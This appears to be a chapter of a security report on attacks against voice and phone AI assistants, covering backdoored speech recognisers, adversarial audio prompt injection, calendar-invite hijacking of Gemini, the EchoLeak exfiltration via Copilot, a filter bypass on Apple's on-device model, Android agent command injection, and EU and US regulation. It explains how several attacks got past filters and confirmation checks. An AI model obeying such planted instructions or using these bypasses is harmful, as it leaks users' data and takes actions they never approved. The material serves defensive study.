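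An attacker needs only one payment, and the target may speak to the assistant many times. If each clip had an independent 45% chance of success, three clips would give an 83% chance of at least one payment. In practice the attempts would not be fully independent, since an agent that refuses a request once may well refuse it again.

Help Net Security's *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* points out that the agents received what looked like a direct request from their user. A rule to distrust strangers' emails would not have helped, and it would not help against a poisoned chat template either. An agent could still have noticed that a remark on another subject oddly ended with a request for $5,000, and asked about it. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may be more careful, but they also could not tell from the transcript that Dench never said the words.

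A less conspicuous version of the attack reverses the meaning of a sentence by adding or removing "not". "I did not approve the payment" could become "I did approve the payment", and a reader might not suspect the software. This worked on 35% of suitable clips with Whisper-medium, but on only 13% without the first phase of training. This version also damaged the model more, raising its errors on FLEURS to 19.7 per 100 words.

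### Retraining the tampered models

Further training removed the backdoor from Whisper-medium almost completely. After the model was trained on VoxPopuli, a collection of speeches from the European Parliament, the backdoor's success rate fell from 55% to 2.3% in the version that targeted Patel and from 66% to 0% in the version that targeted Watts. The speeches had nothing to do with either actor, so a company could remove such a backdoor by accident while adapting the model to its own recordings.

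The same treatment worked poorly on the smaller Qwen model. Retraining on VoxPopuli lowered the attack's success rate from 42% to 19% for Patel, but only from 51% to 46% for Watts. Retraining on celebrity recordings that didn't include the target lowered it to 2.8% for Patel and 30% for Watts. The backdoor disappeared for both when the recordings included the target with correct transcripts, but a defender usually won't know who the target is. The team did not retrain Parakeet, so it is unclear whether its backdoor is as easy to remove as Whisper's.

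They also tried software that disguises a voice before it reaches the recogniser. One program, which replaces the speaker's voice with an artificial one, cut the attack's success rate to almost zero. But when the attacker included disguised recordings in the training data, the rate on Whisper-medium recovered to 64% for Patel and 53% for Watts. The results do not show whether such a model would also misfire on other people's disguised voices.

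### Sounds that deceive an untampered model

Voice assistants have long acted on sounds that did not come from their owners. In January 2017 a television presenter repeated a child's order for a dollhouse, and Alexa devices in viewers' homes ordered dollhouses too. Later that year, *DolphinAttack* (2017) showed that an attacker could send spoken commands on ultrasound, which is too high for people to hear. A microphone slightly distorts such a signal, and the distortion recreates the speech at frequencies that the assistant can process. The researchers used this method to start a FaceTime call on an iPhone and to manipulate the navigation system of an Audi.

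The attacker needed special equipment close to the device. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reports successful attacks from just over three metres on an Android phone and just over two metres on an Amazon Echo. Ultrasound fades faster than audible sound, and according to *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023), a detector that uses this difference identified inaudible commands with 99% accuracy.

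In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid their commands in ordinary recordings instead. They presented the work at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May. Their method produces an adversarial input that makes an untampered model give the attacker's chosen output. The attacker looks for the altered recording *x*′ that solves this problem:

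minimise *L*(*M*(*x*′, *c*), *r*), subject to ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ < ε

Here *x* is the original recording, *x*′ is the altered recording, *c* is the user's request, and *M*(*x*′, *c*) is the model's output given *x*′ and *c*. The attacker wants the reply *r*, and the loss *L* is low when the model gives *r* a high probability. The size of the change, ‖*x*′ − *x*‖, has to stay below the limit ε so that the recording still sounds much the same.

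The attacker leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts the recording in many small steps, much as an analyst using trigger inversion adjusts a patch of pixels. At 16,000 numbers per second, a common rate for speech models, a 15-second recording contains 240,000 numbers. If changing each number raised the score of the attacker's desired reply by only 0.0001, and the effects added up, changing them all would raise it by 24. Calculating these effects requires the model's weights, so the method works directly only on models whose weights the attacker has.

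The attacker usually doesn't know what the user will ask, so Chen and colleagues prepared each recording with many different requests and pushed the model to pay more attention to the recording than to the request. On one model, recordings prepared for a single request worked with 18 to 65% of new requests, depending on the attacker's goal. Recordings prepared with many requests worked with more than 77%.

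The reply can be a false statement, a phishing link or a command for one of the assistant's tools. The team tested 13 models with between two and nine billion weights, including some designed for phones, such as Google's Gemma 3n and Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal. Average success rates were 79 to 96%, depending on the kind of misbehaviour, but only 15 to 42% for SpeechGPT. That model converts all sound into just 1,000 possible audio tokens, which probably leaves an attacker less room for fine adjustments.

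Three of the models could use tools. In the most elaborate test, the recording told the assistant to look up the user's calendar and email the entries to the attacker. This worked 95% of the time on Ultravox and 83% on Phi-4-Multimodal, but only 59% on Mistral's Voxtral Mini, which often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

The team also attacked models that Microsoft and Mistral offer as online services. Unauthorised tool commands worked 58% of the time on Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and 65% on Voxtral Mini. On the larger Voxtral Small, whose weights the team had not used, they worked 41% of the time, and phishing links only 14%. These figures overstate the attack's success rate, because the researchers sent only recordings that had already worked on their own copies of the models.

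Futurism quotes Meng Chen as saying that it takes "just half an hour to train this signal". The measured time was 32 minutes on two data-centre graphics cards, for a one-minute recording and the smallest of the 13 models. The attack also had a simple goal, which was to make the model claim that it could not process the sound. With a ten-minute recording, preparation took 107 minutes and the success rate dropped from 97% to 58%. But once a recording works, the attacker can use it on any number of people who have the same model.

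### Inaudible or merely unnoticed

The hidden sounds are in the normal range of hearing, and the researchers shaped them to resemble the echo of a room. A listener might well hear the echo but have no reason to suspect it, especially in music, which often has some already. Futurism calls the sounds inaudible and "completely undetectable to the human ear", which the study does not show.

The researchers used measurements rather than human listeners. The power of the change was roughly 1/800 of the recording's, but they compared the altered recording with a copy of the original to which they had added a natural echo, so this figure leaves out the echo. Even by that comparison, speech scored only 3.16 on an automated quality scale that goes up to about 4.5.

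In an earlier study, *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), listeners reported noise in 83% of altered clips that the researchers had designed to be imperceptible and to survive playback in a room, compared with 6% of clean clips. An echo may be less noticeable than that noise, but only a listening test could confirm this. It is therefore reasonable to describe the attack as intended to go unnoticed, and to keep "inaudible" for the ultrasonic commands of 2017.

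The team sent its recordings to the models as data and did not test complete devices, so it has not demonstrated the scenario in Futurism's article, where a video playing in the background takes over a nearby smart speaker. According to *ClearMask* (2025), adversarial audio often fails when a loudspeaker plays it, because the room's echo disturbs the small changes the attack depends on. Some researchers have partly overcome this by measuring the echo and adjusting for it. For now, the more realistic danger is an audio file that someone gives to an assistant, such as a voice message to summarise, or one that an agent downloads by itself.

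Plain speech may be a more practical attack in a real room. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) studies spoken instructions played while the user is speaking and tests them on 11 agents, including one that uses Gemini 3 Pro. It also includes trials in physical surroundings and people's judgments of how noticeable the attack is.

Chen and colleagues reported their findings to Microsoft and Mistral. Microsoft replied that the study used "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself" and that Microsoft offers developers tools to add protection in their own apps. Mistral did not respond to a request for comment from the magazine IEEE Spectrum. Microsoft is right that an app can block a command its model has produced, but relying on apps to do so leaves the user's safety to each developer, who may not know that a recording can contain commands.

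### Which defences help

Speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to the device's owner, would have stopped the television presenter's voice from ordering dollhouses. It doesn't stop the Imperial backdoor, because the target really is speaking. It might even do harm, because the device could treat a false transcript as the words of a verified user. It also can't stop adversarial audio in a file that the owner has asked the assistant to summarise.

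Voices are also becoming weaker proof of identity, since anyone can use a cloning program like the one in the Imperial study. IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as a Bank CEO and Cloned a Lawyer's Voice* (2026) describes a fraud in which a cloned voice reportedly helped persuade the bank Fideuram to transfer $108 million. That fraud deceived people, but a cloned voice might also deceive a device that accepts a voice as a password.

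Requiring users to confirm payments outside the voice system works against both attacks. A banking app could show the amount and recipient on the screen and wait for the user to tap a button. Dench would then see a transfer she had never requested. Help Net Security also recommends confirming payments through a separate channel. Voxtral Mini's lower rate in the calendar test suggests that a model's own questions help somewhat, but a manipulated model may not ask them, so the app should require confirmation whatever the model does.

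A spoken "yes" is much weaker protection, because a tampered recogniser also transcribes the answer, and an attacker could train it to transcribe the target's "no" as "yes". Even if the recogniser has not been tampered with, the user may not know what they are agreeing to. IT之家's *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞，黑客利用特殊构造通知信息为AI“下毒”* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini could take a spoken "yes" as consent to a question that was hidden in a link and that it had not read aloud. Confirmation also protects only actions, so it would not correct a missing "not" in a transcript or a false summary of a meeting.

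Retraining is worthwhile for anyone using a recogniser that a stranger has fine-tuned, particularly a version of Whisper. An untampered model has no backdoor to remove, but retraining it might still make adversarial audio less reliable, because an attacker with only the public weights would be preparing recordings for a slightly different model. The lower success rates on Voxtral Small offer some support for this, though the study didn't include a test of retraining as a defence.

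Chen and colleagues tested several ways of detecting altered recordings. Warning the model about hidden instructions had little effect on most of the attacks. Asking it to check whether its reply matched the user's request caught only 28% of them. Monitoring the model's attention caught 93% of the altered recordings, and 98% of the warnings were correct. When the researchers prepared recordings that drew less of the model's attention, this method caught 69%, and the attack's success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points.

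For assistants that use transcripts, a developer could also run a second recogniser from an unrelated company before any payment. The second recogniser is unlikely to contain the same backdoor, so a request for $5,000 that appears in only one transcript would be a clear warning. Recognisers without a backdoor often disagree too, and the untampered Whisper-medium made about 12 errors per 100 words on the parliamentary speeches. The check would therefore have to compare only the amount, the recipient and the request itself.

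## Phone assistants that obey text planted by an attacker

Hiding commands in sound takes careful preparation, but an attacker can also write them in ordinary text. Phone assistants read messages, emails, calendar entries and web pages for their owners, and strangers can write all of these. In 2025 and 2026, researchers used planted text to misdirect AI products from Google, Microsoft and Apple. The three companies blocked the reported attacks but have not removed the weakness that made them possible.

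### Why a model cannot reliably separate data from instructions

A phone assistant has the same weakness as recruiting software that obeys a line hidden in a CV. When the phone's owner asks what Anna wrote, the assistant's software combines Anna's message and the owner's question into a single text for the model. Because of its training, the model usually reports Anna's words and obeys the owner's, but unusual text in her message can make the model obey it instead.

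Developers can put markers around outside text and tell the model not to obey anything between them. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, recommend this for Microsoft's office assistant. This helps, but the markers are text too, so an attacker can imitate them. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, began their planted text with fake markers for the end of a list of calendar events and the start of instructions.

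Software could strip out imitation markers, but a planted instruction can also look like normal correspondence. "Please send me the figures by Friday" is something to report if the owner wants a summary of the email, but a task if the owner has told the assistant to deal with their inbox. No filter that looks only at the words can tell which it is. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) covers 116 papers and traces every attack on agents' use of tools to a mistake about whose orders the agent is following.

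### From a calendar invitation to an open window

When Apple announced that Siri would be able to act inside apps, Willison asked what would happen if a text message told Siri to forward a password-reset email to the sender, and the owner then asked for a summary of that message. Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated a similar sequence with Google's Gemini:

1. The attacker sends a Google Calendar invitation with instructions in its title. If the owner's calendar accepts invitations from everyone, the event appears there without the owner doing anything.
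2. The owner asks Gemini about the week's events. Gemini fetches the titles, and the planted one becomes part of the conversation.
3. The title tells Gemini to wait until the owner says something like "thanks". This delay gets around one of Google's safeguards, which stopped the part of Gemini that reads the calendar from starting other tools directly. The main model can start them, and it now has the planted text in its conversation.
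4. The owner thanks Gemini, which uses its access to Google Home to open the windows, turn on the lights or start the boiler.

The attacker never had permission to control the house, but Google Home received a valid command from Gemini, which the owner had authorised. This makes Gemini a confused deputy. The owner might not have seen the planted event title, because Gemini displayed only the first five events unless asked for more, according to Kaspersky's *Attacks on Gemini*.

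Nassi and colleagues demonstrated 14 scenarios on their own accounts. In some, Gemini deleted calendar events or, on an Android phone, joined a Zoom call and streamed video of the owner. They reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google responded by requesting confirmation more often before sensitive actions, handling links more strictly, and adding classifiers meant to detect planted instructions. It said that all users had these protections before the study came out.

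### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

An assistant can leak private data without controlling a house or sending a message. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, a security research team, told Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot leak this material. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the attack worked.

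The email covered common office subjects, such as staff leave, so that Copilot would fetch it for many different questions. Its instructions appeared to address the human recipient and never mentioned AI, which got them past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions. The instructions were to put the most sensitive information available into the web address of an image. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, Copilot included the image in its answer. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent out the address with the sensitive information in it.

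Microsoft had two further safeguards against this. Copilot removed links to outside sites, but it missed one way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that passed requests on to any address. "Zero-click" means the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, although they did have to use Copilot.

Willison (2025) describes the dangerous combination as access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. A phone assistant can easily have all three. EchoLeak shows that the way to send data out may not be obvious, since Copilot could not send emails by itself but could leak data by displaying a picture.

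Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US vulnerability database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers that used the flaw. The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. The attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. It sent the data from ChatGPT's own servers, so a company that monitored only its employees' computers could have missed the theft.

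### Apple's on-device model

Copilot and ChatGPT run in data centres. Running a model on the phone keeps the owner's data out of them, but the model still has to process text that strangers wrote. Apple Intelligence includes a small language model that apps can use through the operating system. RSAC, the company behind the RSA security conference, attacked it with text that an app might pick up from a web page or an email.

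RSAC's *Rotten Apples* explains that the attack had to overcome the model's training and what appeared to be two filters, one for input and one for output. To overcome the training, the researchers used a computer search to find strings that look like gibberish but make the model follow whatever instruction is placed between them. An attacker can reuse the same strings with a new instruction. To get past the filters, the researchers had the model write forbidden words backwards, with a formatting character that makes a screen display them the right way round.

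Each test combined an ordinary task, such as correcting spelling, with a Wikipedia paragraph and a hidden instruction to produce an offensive sentence. The attack worked in 76 of 100 tests, which is consistent with a true success rate of roughly 67 to 83%. RSAC reported the attack to Apple on 15 October 2025, and Apple released protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4 on 24 March 2026.

The 76% figure measures control over what the model writes. If an app only displays a summary, an attacker can show the owner an insult, a false statement or a link to a fraudulent site. This may be harmful, but the owner still has to believe the text or act on it. If the app lets the model change something, the attacker could do damage directly. RSAC therefore says that the possible harm depends on which data and functions each app's developer lets the model use.

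The researchers tested one such action. RSAC's Petros Efstathopoulos says in The Register's *Security researchers tricked Apple Intelligence into cursing at users* (2026) that they confirmed the attack could add an entry to the owner's contacts. An attacker could save their own number under "mom", so that a later request for money from that number would seem to come from the owner's mother. The 76% success rate does not apply to this test. RSAC mentions health data and family videos only as things an attacker might reach.

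RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* estimates that between 100,000 and more than 1 million people were using apps exposed to the attack. The estimate is based on the number of App Store reviews, and its tenfold range comes entirely from the assumption that 0.5 to 5% of customers write one. RSAC's figure refers to users, although The Register mentions up to 1 million apps. RSAC saw no sign that criminals had used the attack.

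### Agents that operate an Android phone from a computer

Some agents operate a phone much as a person does, by looking at the screen and tapping. In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested five such open-source agents: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. The agent's program runs on a computer connected to the phone through Android's debugging mode, a feature for software developers. The program takes a screenshot, sends it to a model that can interpret images, carries out the tap or typing the model returns, and repeats this until the task is finished.

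The researchers devised seven attacks that each start from a malicious app on the phone. Every agent they tested was vulnerable to at least six, and Mobile-Agent-v3 was vulnerable to all seven.

| What the malicious app does | Special permission it needs | Agents affected |
|---|---|---|
| Shows nearly invisible text | Drawing over other apps | All five |
| Puts text behind the screen's rounded corners or camera cutout | Drawing over other apps | All five |
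| Covers a real app with a fake login page | Accessibility | All five |
| Alters a screenshot before the agent collects it | Shared storage | All except MobA |
| Intercepts text on its way to the phone's keyboard | None | Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM, MobA |
| Reads what the agent types | Accessibility | All five |
| Plants text that the computer runs as a command | Depends on how it plants the text | All except Open-AutoGLM |

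The accessibility permission is intended for aids such as screen readers. It lets an app follow what happens in other apps, and the owner has to switch it on.

A model can read the nearly invisible text in a screenshot even when a person would probably miss it. Black letters at 2% opacity darken a white background by only about 5 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image. Research on human vision suggests that most people would not notice this difference, but it remains in the pixel values the model receives. All six models tested, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, read such text in at least 18 of 20 attempts. The hidden text was a harmless phrase, so the test did not show whether the models would obey hidden instructions.

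A longer test against AppAgent showed that an agent's obedience to planted text could have consequences beyond the phone. The user had asked the agent to send a message to a friend. The malicious app first displayed a faint notice telling the agent to wait a few seconds before its next screenshot, which gave the app more time to alter the screenshot file. The app then added an instruction to the screenshot to type a certain text instead of the user's message, and the model followed it.

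To type on the phone, AppAgent's program on the computer inserts the model's text into a command and passes it to the computer's command interpreter. The planted text contained a character that the interpreter treats as the end of one command and the start of another, so the computer ran the rest of the text as a separate command. This gave a phone app with two fairly ordinary permissions control of the connected computer. In this test the command only created a file, but a criminal could have used one that installs malware.

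That last step involves the same mistake that allows SQL injection, and it can be fixed the same way, by keeping the text separate from the command. Open-AutoGLM does this, and the attack on the computer failed against it. The step before, in which the model mistook words on the screen for an instruction from its user, has no such fix.

The attacks require a malicious app on the phone, an agent in the middle of a task and debugging mode switched on. Most phone owners never use such an agent, and the study did not cover iPhones or built-in assistants such as Samsung's Bixby. The researchers suggest that an attacker could do without the malicious app by hiding instructions in the colours of a picture and sending it through a messaging app, but they did not test this from start to finish.

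Zidong Zhang told The Hacker News that the team had no evidence that anyone had used the attacks outside the laboratory. The agents' maintainers had not answered the team's emails, and on 17 July 2026 The Hacker News found that all five projects still had the weaknesses.

### Signal's argument against agents in the operating system

The leaders of Signal, an encrypted messaging app, think that building agents into operating systems endangers even well-protected apps. In *AI Agent, AI Spy*, a December 2025 talk, Tiwari and Whittaker argue that operating systems used to be fairly neutral managers of a device's resources, but that a system with a built-in agent pursues its own goals, and its maker has the final say over them. One of their examples is Microsoft's Recall, which keeps a searchable record of what the user does on a computer.

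Signal encrypts a message so that nobody can read it in transit, but the recipient's phone has to decrypt it to display it. After that, its safety depends on the operating system keeping other software out. An AI agent that arranges a dinner may need the owner's messages, calendar and payment card, so the operating system lets it reach across apps. Someone who hijacks the agent can then read the messages without breaking the encryption, and Signal's programmers cannot prevent it. In The Star's *AI agents ‘perilous’ for secure apps such as Signal, Whittaker says* (2026), Meredith Whittaker, Signal's president, calls this "breaking the blood-brain barrier" between the app and the operating system.

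Later research on Gemini supports much of this. One of the three researchers behind the calendar attack, Or Yair, found that Gemini could pick up planted instructions from the notifications of any messaging app, including Signal. Gemini also reads out genuine messages from the same notifications, after Signal has decrypted them. But Whittaker's claim that the agent has "effectively root permissions", meaning almost unlimited control of the device, goes further than this evidence. Gemini read Signal's notifications, not its stored messages, and the phone's owner can withdraw its access to notifications. The sender has no such control and cannot tell whether the recipient's assistant will read the message.

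Platform makers have responded more to the danger of hijacking than to the question of who controls the system. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes protections for Gemini that include classifiers, security reminders to the model, the removal of suspicious links, requests for confirmation and warnings to the user. Apple did not answer The Register's questions, but its design partly addresses the danger because apps can reach the on-device model only through the operating system. RSAC considers this an advantage because the operating system can enforce rules and watch for misuse.

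Microsoft's position is closer to Signal's. In May 2026, it warned developers that "your LLM is not a security boundary" when describing flaws in its own agent-building software, The Hacker News reports. If the model cannot protect the data, something outside it must. On a phone, the operating system mostly does this, so Signal would still depend on the operating system's maker. Signal's leaders therefore want to give app developers more say over what an agent can reach, and users finer controls over it.

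### Filters, limited permissions and confirmation

Filters are the easiest protection for owners, because they require no effort and the company can improve them at any time. Google stopped Yair's notification attack in November 2025 by updating a classifier. But attackers have got past the filters of all three companies, and they can keep trying. If a filter catches 99% of planted messages and an attacker sends 100 different ones, each with an independent chance of getting through, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. Real attackers also learn from their failures. In Google's tests of defences for the older Gemini 2.0, attacks that adapted to the defence had a higher success rate in 16 of 24 cases, according to SecurityWeek.

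Limiting an assistant's permissions works no matter how cleverly the attacker words the message. An assistant that cannot read notifications never receives the instructions in them, and one without access to Google Home cannot open a window. Kaspersky explains how owners can turn off both kinds of access in Gemini, and suggests hiding message previews so that a notification shows only that a message has arrived. These limits make the assistant less useful, because an owner who turns off its access to notifications can no longer have messages read aloud in the car.

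A company can set narrower limits based on where a text came from. In Ravia's view, the central fault in EchoLeak was that an outside email could direct Copilot to an organisation's confidential data. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft has reportedly added options to exclude outside emails from Copilot's answers in some situations. Ordinary software has to enforce such limits, because a model that has read a planted instruction may ignore them. The limits must also cover side effects such as loading a picture.

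Asking the owner to confirm an action protects them only if they understand the question. After the calendar attack, Google blocked the trick of waiting for the owner to say "thanks", and the trick failed every time Yair tried it. SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) explains how Yair got around the new check, which seemed to compare the owner's reply with Gemini's last question. Planted text made Gemini ask in Chinese whether to open the window, then ask in English whether that was all the owner needed. An owner who knew no Chinese would probably take the first question for a glitch and say "yes" to the second. Hiding the first question in a link, as described in the section on voice input, also worked. Yair could also use these methods to plant false information in Gemini's long-term memory, which all the devices on the owner's account share.

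The model may also fail to request confirmation. Open-AutoGLM requests it when its model classifies an action as sensitive, but Zhang and colleagues point out that planted text on the screen can make a dangerous action look routine. They recommend basing confirmation on the type of action, regardless of how the model classifies it. Even then, confirmation could not have stopped EchoLeak or the interception of typed text, because the assistant took no step in either case that would normally require it.

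*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and found 660 cases where a source proposed a particular safeguard against a particular attack. Only 278 of these (42%) came with a direct test, and few of the tests showed strong protection.

For actions that could do serious harm, the best-supported choice is to combine fixed limits with on-screen confirmation, as with voice payments. For example, Gemini could still read out a stranger's invitation, but for the rest of that conversation the phone's own software would not open a window until the owner tapped a button labelled "Open the bedroom window". An owner who was driving would have to wait until the car had stopped to tap it.

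## The EU Cyber Resilience Act and bans on Chinese AI

Manufacturers have so far largely decided for themselves how well to protect the AI in their products, but governments are now limiting that choice. The European Union is introducing security rules for almost every connected product on its market, wherever it was made. The United States and several other countries have told officials to stop using one Chinese supplier, DeepSeek.

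### Products the Act covers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect, even indirectly, to a device or network. This includes phones, cameras, apps and operating systems, as well as components sold separately, such as AI accelerators. The Act excludes cars, medical devices and certified aircraft equipment, which have their own EU rules, and products developed only for defence.

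The Act also treats a manufacturer's remote software as part of its product if the product needs that software to perform one of its functions. It therefore covers an assistant together with its maker's own cloud model, but not an independent company's cloud service that the assistant uses.

It is less clear whether a model counts as a product by itself. The Act defines software as computer code, but a file of weights contains numbers rather than instructions. The question matters less once a manufacturer builds the model into a camera, because the Act's duties then apply to the whole camera.

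Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirmed in September. The duty to report attacks began on 11 September 2026. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the European Commission's guidance on the Act is non-binding and changed neither date. The same source notes that, as of 27 July, the EU had not formally listed any technical standard that companies could follow to show compliance, so manufacturers did not know exactly how an inspector would check it.

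### What manufacturers have to do

A manufacturer has to assess a product's security risks before selling it, and may not sell it with known vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit. The default settings must be secure, and the product must protect its data, programs and settings against unauthorised changes.

The Act also makes manufacturers responsible for other people's components that they use, including free ones. Manufacturers must exercise "due diligence", for example by checking that a component receives regular security updates, looking it up in databases of known vulnerabilities or running extra tests. Riskier components require more checking. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must fix it in its own product and tell whoever maintains the component.

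Security updates must be free and continue for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. The manufacturer must also keep a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the software components in the product.

The Act sets strict deadlines for reporting security problems. Suppose a camera maker learns at 9 a.m. on Monday that criminals are exploiting a flaw in its camera. It must send an early warning to the EU's cybersecurity agency and a national response team by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The company must also inform the affected users. The first two deadlines also apply to severe incidents, such as a break-in that could put malicious code into the product.

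The reporting duties cover products already on the market (Jones Day, 2026), but the update duties generally do not. If criminals exploited one of the vulnerable accelerators described in *Speed Kills* in a camera sold in 2026, the camera's maker would have to report the attack, but the Act would not require it to issue a new driver.

### Open-source suppliers

Someone who publishes free software without making money from it has almost no duties under the Act. A company counts as a manufacturer if it gives software away to sell other services through it, or charges more than its costs for support. "Open-source software stewards", such as foundations that support a project over a long period, fall between the two and face lighter rules than manufacturers.

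Hosting software on an open repository does not by itself make a site a supplier either, so a hub such as Hugging Face would not take on a manufacturer's duties by hosting a model someone else made. This protects volunteers, who might otherwise stop publishing, but it leaves nearly all the checking to the company that puts the model into a product. The Commission may set up voluntary security attestations for open-source software, which could spare camera makers from each testing the same library.

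### A smart camera with a downloaded model

Suppose a company plans to sell a home security camera in 2028 that alerts the owner when it detects a person. The company downloads a free detection model from a hub, runs it with an open-source library and buys an accelerator from a chip maker. The Act classes security cameras as "important" products, along with operating systems and smart-home assistants, so the camera must pass a stricter assessment than an ordinary gadget.

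Suppose also that the model has the backdoor from Kaspersky's example and overlooks people whenever a cup is in the picture. The company does its due diligence and finds a good update history. The model appears in no vulnerability database, because nobody has discovered the backdoor, and it passes extra tests on ordinary pictures. The company could scan the weights, but a clean result would not rule out a backdoor, as TrojAI showed. The company could comply with the Act in good faith and still sell a camera with the backdoor in it.

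The component list would not expose the backdoor either. An ordinary list may say little about a model, but two common formats now have fields for AI. According to Garberding (2026), the CycloneDX format can record a model's architecture, training settings, datasets and test results, while SPDX 3.0 has fields for training methods and known limitations. A sample entry for the language model Llama 3.1 gives its name, version, location on Hugging Face and licence. A detailed list for the camera might look like this:

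| Part of the camera | What the list could record | What it would not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Library that runs the model | Name, version, supplier | Malicious code that nobody has found yet |
| Detection model | Name, version, source, licence | That a cup makes it overlook people |
| Training data | Names of the picture collections | Doctored pictures in those collections |
| Accelerator | Version of its driver | A malicious circuit in the chip |

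If researchers announce that a version of the model has a backdoor, the company can use the list to find which of its cameras contain that version and send them a replacement model. Without the list, engineers might need days to find those cameras. The exact version matters because the Mir2k attackers on Hugging Face changed their models after publishing them.

The legal minimum is weaker than the table suggests. A list only has to cover "top-level dependencies", the components the manufacturer included directly. LiteLLM often reached developers inside other tools, so a minimal list could have left it out. The authorities can ask for the lists, but manufacturers don't have to publish them, so the camera's owner may never learn which AI model it contains.

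The reporting duty begins when the manufacturer becomes aware of reliable evidence of an attack. A burglar who exploited the backdoor might not trigger it, because a failure to detect a person in one recording would look like an ordinary error.

### How the AI Act fits in

The Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements do not mention backdoors or other attacks specific to AI, but Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act calls for measures, where appropriate, against several such attacks. These are data poisoning (tampering with training data), model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components) and adversarial examples (inputs that cause an untampered model to make mistakes). The camera's cup backdoor would count as model poisoning.

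However, Article 15 applies only to AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. A home camera that only detects people probably isn't high-risk, but a system that identifies strangers by their faces might be. Makers of many everyday products will therefore have no explicit legal duty to consider model poisoning, although their general risk assessment should include it.

A high-risk product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, provided the manufacturer's formal declaration demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 demands. Without this condition, there could have been a loophole, because the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements are so general. How strict the condition is will depend on what assessors accept as a demonstration.

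The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added this link to the AI Act and postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026. The rules for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as certain biometric systems, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for safety components of regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A manufacturer that starts selling a system before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same design without meeting the new rules.

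### The bans on DeepSeek

The Cyber Resilience Act lets EU countries restrict suppliers for "non-technical" reasons, provided they respect other EU law, but they may not add their own technical security requirements for products on the general market. The United States has gone much further in restricting suppliers for such reasons.

On 19 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security published an order against DeepSeek, a Chinese company that makes open-weight models. TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* reports that the order dates from late July and does not cover the Department of Defense, part of which had banned DeepSeek in January 2025. Civilian agencies must remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' products developed using DeepSeek, and may not buy new ones. Agencies have 60 days to request exemptions for essential work, according to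 Yeni Şafak's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian networks over security risks*.

The order followed bans by the Navy, the Commerce Department and several US states. ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* also lists bans in Australia, South Korea and Taiwan. These restrictions apply to official systems, and American consumers can still use DeepSeek. The No Adversarial AI Act, a wider bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would bar federal agencies from using AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with some exceptions.

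The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* reports that in July the US Federal Communications Commission also voted to bar sales of devices containing key hardware from Chinese companies it considers security risks. Unlike the DeepSeek order, this affects what consumers can buy.

Homeland Security's notice warns that DeepSeek's models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". This is essentially the Trojan horse argument, but the notice combines it with other concerns, which need different evidence and remedies.

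### Data, legal pressure and hidden behaviour

The most straightforward concern is data sent abroad. Anyone who uses DeepSeek's own app or website sends their questions to servers in China, along with account details that could identify them. An official who asks about a draft policy reveals that the policy exists. Sending this data requires no hidden function, because the service has to receive a question to answer it. An agency can avoid the problem by running the open-weight model on its own machines and blocking their internet access.

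According to Yeni Şafak, the order states that Chinese law gives government cyber and intelligence services extensive authority to access private companies' infrastructure. DeepSeek might therefore have to hand over data against its managers' wishes. A government could also press a company to tamper with its models. This danger mainly affects new versions, because a file that an agency has already downloaded will not change.

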